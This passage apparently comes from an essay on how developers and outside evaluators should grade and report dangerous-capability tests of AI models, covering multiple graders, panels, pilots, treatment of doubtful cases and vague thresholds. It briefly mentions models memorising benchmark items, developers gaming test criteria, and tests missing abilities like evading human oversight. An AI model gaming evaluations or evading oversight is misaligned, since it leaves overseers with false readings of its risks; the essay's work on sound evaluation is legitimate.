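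Evaluators can't publish a score for every combination of choices, since four yes-or-no choices already produce 16 scores. A sensible compromise is to publish the lowest score, the highest score and the score under the definition fixed in advance, along with the choice that changes the score most. Someone still has to decide which definitions are reasonable, and a developer could add an unreasonable one to make a worrying result look uncertain.

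A range also doesn't determine what anybody should do, and METR still had to rely on other evidence for its verdict on Sol. The remedy works best when the developer has said which end of the range it will base its decision on.

### A second grader, and a third for disagreements

Using two graders per transcript, and a third only when they disagree, gives the same verdict as a majority vote of three with less work. If each grader is independently right 90% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of transcripts, so each transcript needs an average of 2.18 grades instead of three. At half an hour per grade, 200 transcripts would take 218 hours, compared with 100 hours for one grader and 300 for three.

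A majority vote is worth roughly twice the cost of a single grader, since it removed most of the error in the break-in example. But it doesn't correct mistakes that the graders share.

Evaluators should also blind their graders, which takes little effort. Graders shouldn't know which model produced a transcript, what the other grader decided, or how close the running total is to the threshold. STREAM requires developers to say whether they blinded their graders, and for full credit they must also explain how they settled disagreements.

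A sample passage in STREAM describes graders who discuss their differences and exclude a response if they can't agree. Excluding responses this way is risky because it removes the borderline cases, much as annulment does in forecasting. In the server example, excluding the 20 restarts would give a score of 35 out of 80, or 44%, compared with 55% if they count as successes and 35% if they count as failures.

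### An independent panel

Many clinical trials already have a central committee that re-judges outcomes, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. Its members usually don't know which treatment the patient received. A Cochrane systematic review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) pooled 47 trials with about 275,000 patients, and compared the treatment effect calculated from the committees' judgements with the effect calculated from the on-site doctors' judgements. The ratio between the two was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

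On average, then, the committees changed almost nothing, even though the procedure is expensive. This should lower expectations for expert panels that regrade AI tests.

But trials compare two groups, and some errors cancel out in a comparison. If doctors miss a fifth of heart attacks in both groups, true rates of 10% and 5% become 8% and 4%, and the drug still appears to halve the risk. A capability threshold has no second group, so the same error can change the result. If a grader misses a fifth of successes, a true rate of 18% becomes 14.4%, and the model falls below a threshold of 15%. The Cochrane result is therefore more relevant to uplift trials such as Active Site's, where a panel would probably add little, than to a score that a developer compares with a fixed number.

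A panel might be more useful for disputes about what a threshold means. A panel could have ruled, before release, on whether "in conjunction with" applied to the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a question that another grader or a larger test could not have settled. However, the trials in the Cochrane review provide no evidence about how well panels settle such disputes.

Much would depend on who appoints the panel and who controls its report. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that it helped write. It refuses funding that depends on its findings, and developers can ask it to redact confidential business information but not unfavourable results. The EU Code generally requires signatories to use outside evaluators for their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already found safe or the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. The Code suggests allowing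 at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A panel that ruled on disputes afterwards would add to that time, which is a drawback for a company trying to release a model before its competitors.

### Trial grading before launch

Of these remedies, checking a test before using it has the best-measured result. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. This result comes from only one benchmark, chosen partly for its complicated scoring, so a simpler test would probably improve less.

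Their method is mostly careful inspection. An evaluator runs some agents on a draft of the test and looks for odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. The evaluator can also write a program that solves each task correctly, which proves that a solution exists and that the grader accepts it. RAND's researchers found that the criteria in their automated biology grader were at first too rigid, and they corrected them over several rounds.

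A small pilot can catch common problems. If an unforeseen case occurs in 5% of attempts, 59 transcripts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer cases need many more transcripts, and a pilot on an older model can't reveal a trick that only the new model can find.

Pilots also carry a risk, because evaluators rewrite the rules after seeing how models behave. According to the international network's guide, rubrics may need refining after early outputs, but evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It would be safer still to run the pilot on a different model and freeze the rules before testing the target model.

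### Counting doubtful cases as dangerous

A developer can also decide in advance how to treat cases its definition leaves open. The natural default is to count them as successes, because a missed capability is usually worse than a false alarm when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score already works this way. In the break-in example, the developer would count administrator access as a success, which would put the model over the threshold.

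The default should apply only when graders report that the definition doesn't settle the case, so the grading form needs a box for reporting this. Otherwise, ordinary grading errors would be treated as doubt about the rule. Suppose two graders, each right 90% of the time, score every attempt independently, and the developer counts a pass from either one. A model with no ability would then score 19% and trigger the safeguards.

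Even then, the developer will sometimes delay or restrict a harmless model, and outsiders will find it harder to tell what a rating means, as with OpenAI's precautionary "High". But the developer will also have a strong incentive to write clearer definitions, because every gap now counts against it. The argument for this remedy depends on which mistake is worse, and no trials comparable to medicine's work on committees support it.

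### Gaming and hazardous details

A developer can train towards exact criteria, whether or not it means to cheat. Some models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, which shows how quickly a public test loses its value.

For each test, SecureBio withholds some tasks from all outside organisations and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it shares. For its other private tasks, it runs the tests itself and doesn't give developers the solutions or scoring information. It reports only overall statistics, so that nobody can work out which questions to train for, and plants identifying strings in the tasks to detect leaks.

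This protects the test but prevents readers from checking the scoring rules. A developer can partly solve that problem by committing to its criteria without publishing them. It could deposit them with a government institute, or publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the text. When the criteria become public, anyone could confirm that they hadn't changed.

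The other worry about publication is that a detailed rubric for a biological weapons test could help an attacker. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out hazardous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. SecureBio also withholds such material and says whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

The objection is sound for questions, answers and some rubrics, but it does not apply to the number of graders, their level of agreement, the treatment of refusals, or the date the developer set its threshold, because nobody could use these to make a weapon.

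### New behaviour, and abilities that are hard to score

Someone who writes exact criteria months before a test can't foresee what the model will do. The criteria may also drift towards whatever is easy to score. The international network's guide warns that automated grading can favour abilities a machine can mark over the ones evaluators care about.

Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that concern EU regulators. About 62% of the relevant coverage addressed a model's tendency to make things up, and 31% addressed its reliability. None addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. The pattern fits the warning, although the analysis covered only public benchmarks and developers have private tests for some of these abilities.

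Looser criteria wouldn't help much, because a test with no questions about self-replication can't measure it under any scoring rule. It makes more sense to keep the scored tests exact and add open-ended probing, which the EU Code requires for this reason. When a model does something the test's author didn't foresee, the evaluator can revise the definition and publish the score under both the original and revised definitions. This takes some work but preserves the benefit of fixing the criteria in advance.

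### Should thresholds stay vague?

A precise threshold in the wrong place may be worse than a vague one. OpenAI's 80% threshold for tacit knowledge depends on an unusual way of combining experts' answers, and a developer that relied on it mechanically could stop investigating a model that scored 79%. Some evidence, such as a red team's impression of a model, doesn't fit into a formula. Hard triggers also increase the pressure to declare that a model lacks a capability. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic.

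Reed and colleagues accept much of this. They think developers can have good reasons for a holistic judgement. They want developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected, but they don't ask for binding thresholds. In a made-up example in STREAM, the developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held, including a 30-point uplift for novices, a red team getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time, and most of an expert panel voting for stronger protections. The developer could still decide otherwise, but it would have to explain why.

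This compromise seems right for descriptions of capability. Phrases like "meaningful" assistance to novices can't be made exact without leaving something out, and experts need room to weigh different kinds of evidence.

The same defence doesn't apply to the rest of a safety policy. A policy doesn't improve anyone's judgement by being unclear about which safeguards apply, who decides, or whether the developer must show that a capability is present or absent. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this kind of rule.

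### When the wording and the purpose conflict

However carefully a developer drafts its criteria, some case will meet the wording but not the purpose. Metaculus generally follows the written criteria and sets aside the background text. The EU Code's recitals, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, instead call for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each commitment in light of its aim of assessing and reducing serious risks.

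Metaculus's approach makes outcomes easier to predict, but a developer could use it to exploit loopholes. The Code's approach closes loopholes but gives more discretion to whoever interprets the purpose, and the developer is usually the first to do so.

A workable rule would have the developer write each criterion's purpose beside it before testing. The wording of the criterion would set the developer's minimum duties, and the purpose could add to them but not reduce them. Under this rule, xAI couldn't have exempted a coding model from its limit on lying by arguing that the limit was meant for chatbots. OpenAI couldn't have used the aim of its misalignment safeguards to add a second condition to them.

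The rule needs an exception for clear mistakes. Otherwise, a developer would have to treat an agent that does nothing as competent at airline customer service because it passed under τ-bench's criteria. The developer should be able to correct such a result if an outside evaluator confirms the mistake and the developer publishes both the original and corrected scores. OpenAI's correction of the exposed key in its simulated network would probably qualify.

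Some disputes would remain even after this, because a threshold can have more than one plausible purpose. Anthropic, for example, would have to say whether its threshold for automated research is meant to detect fast progress or powerful models.
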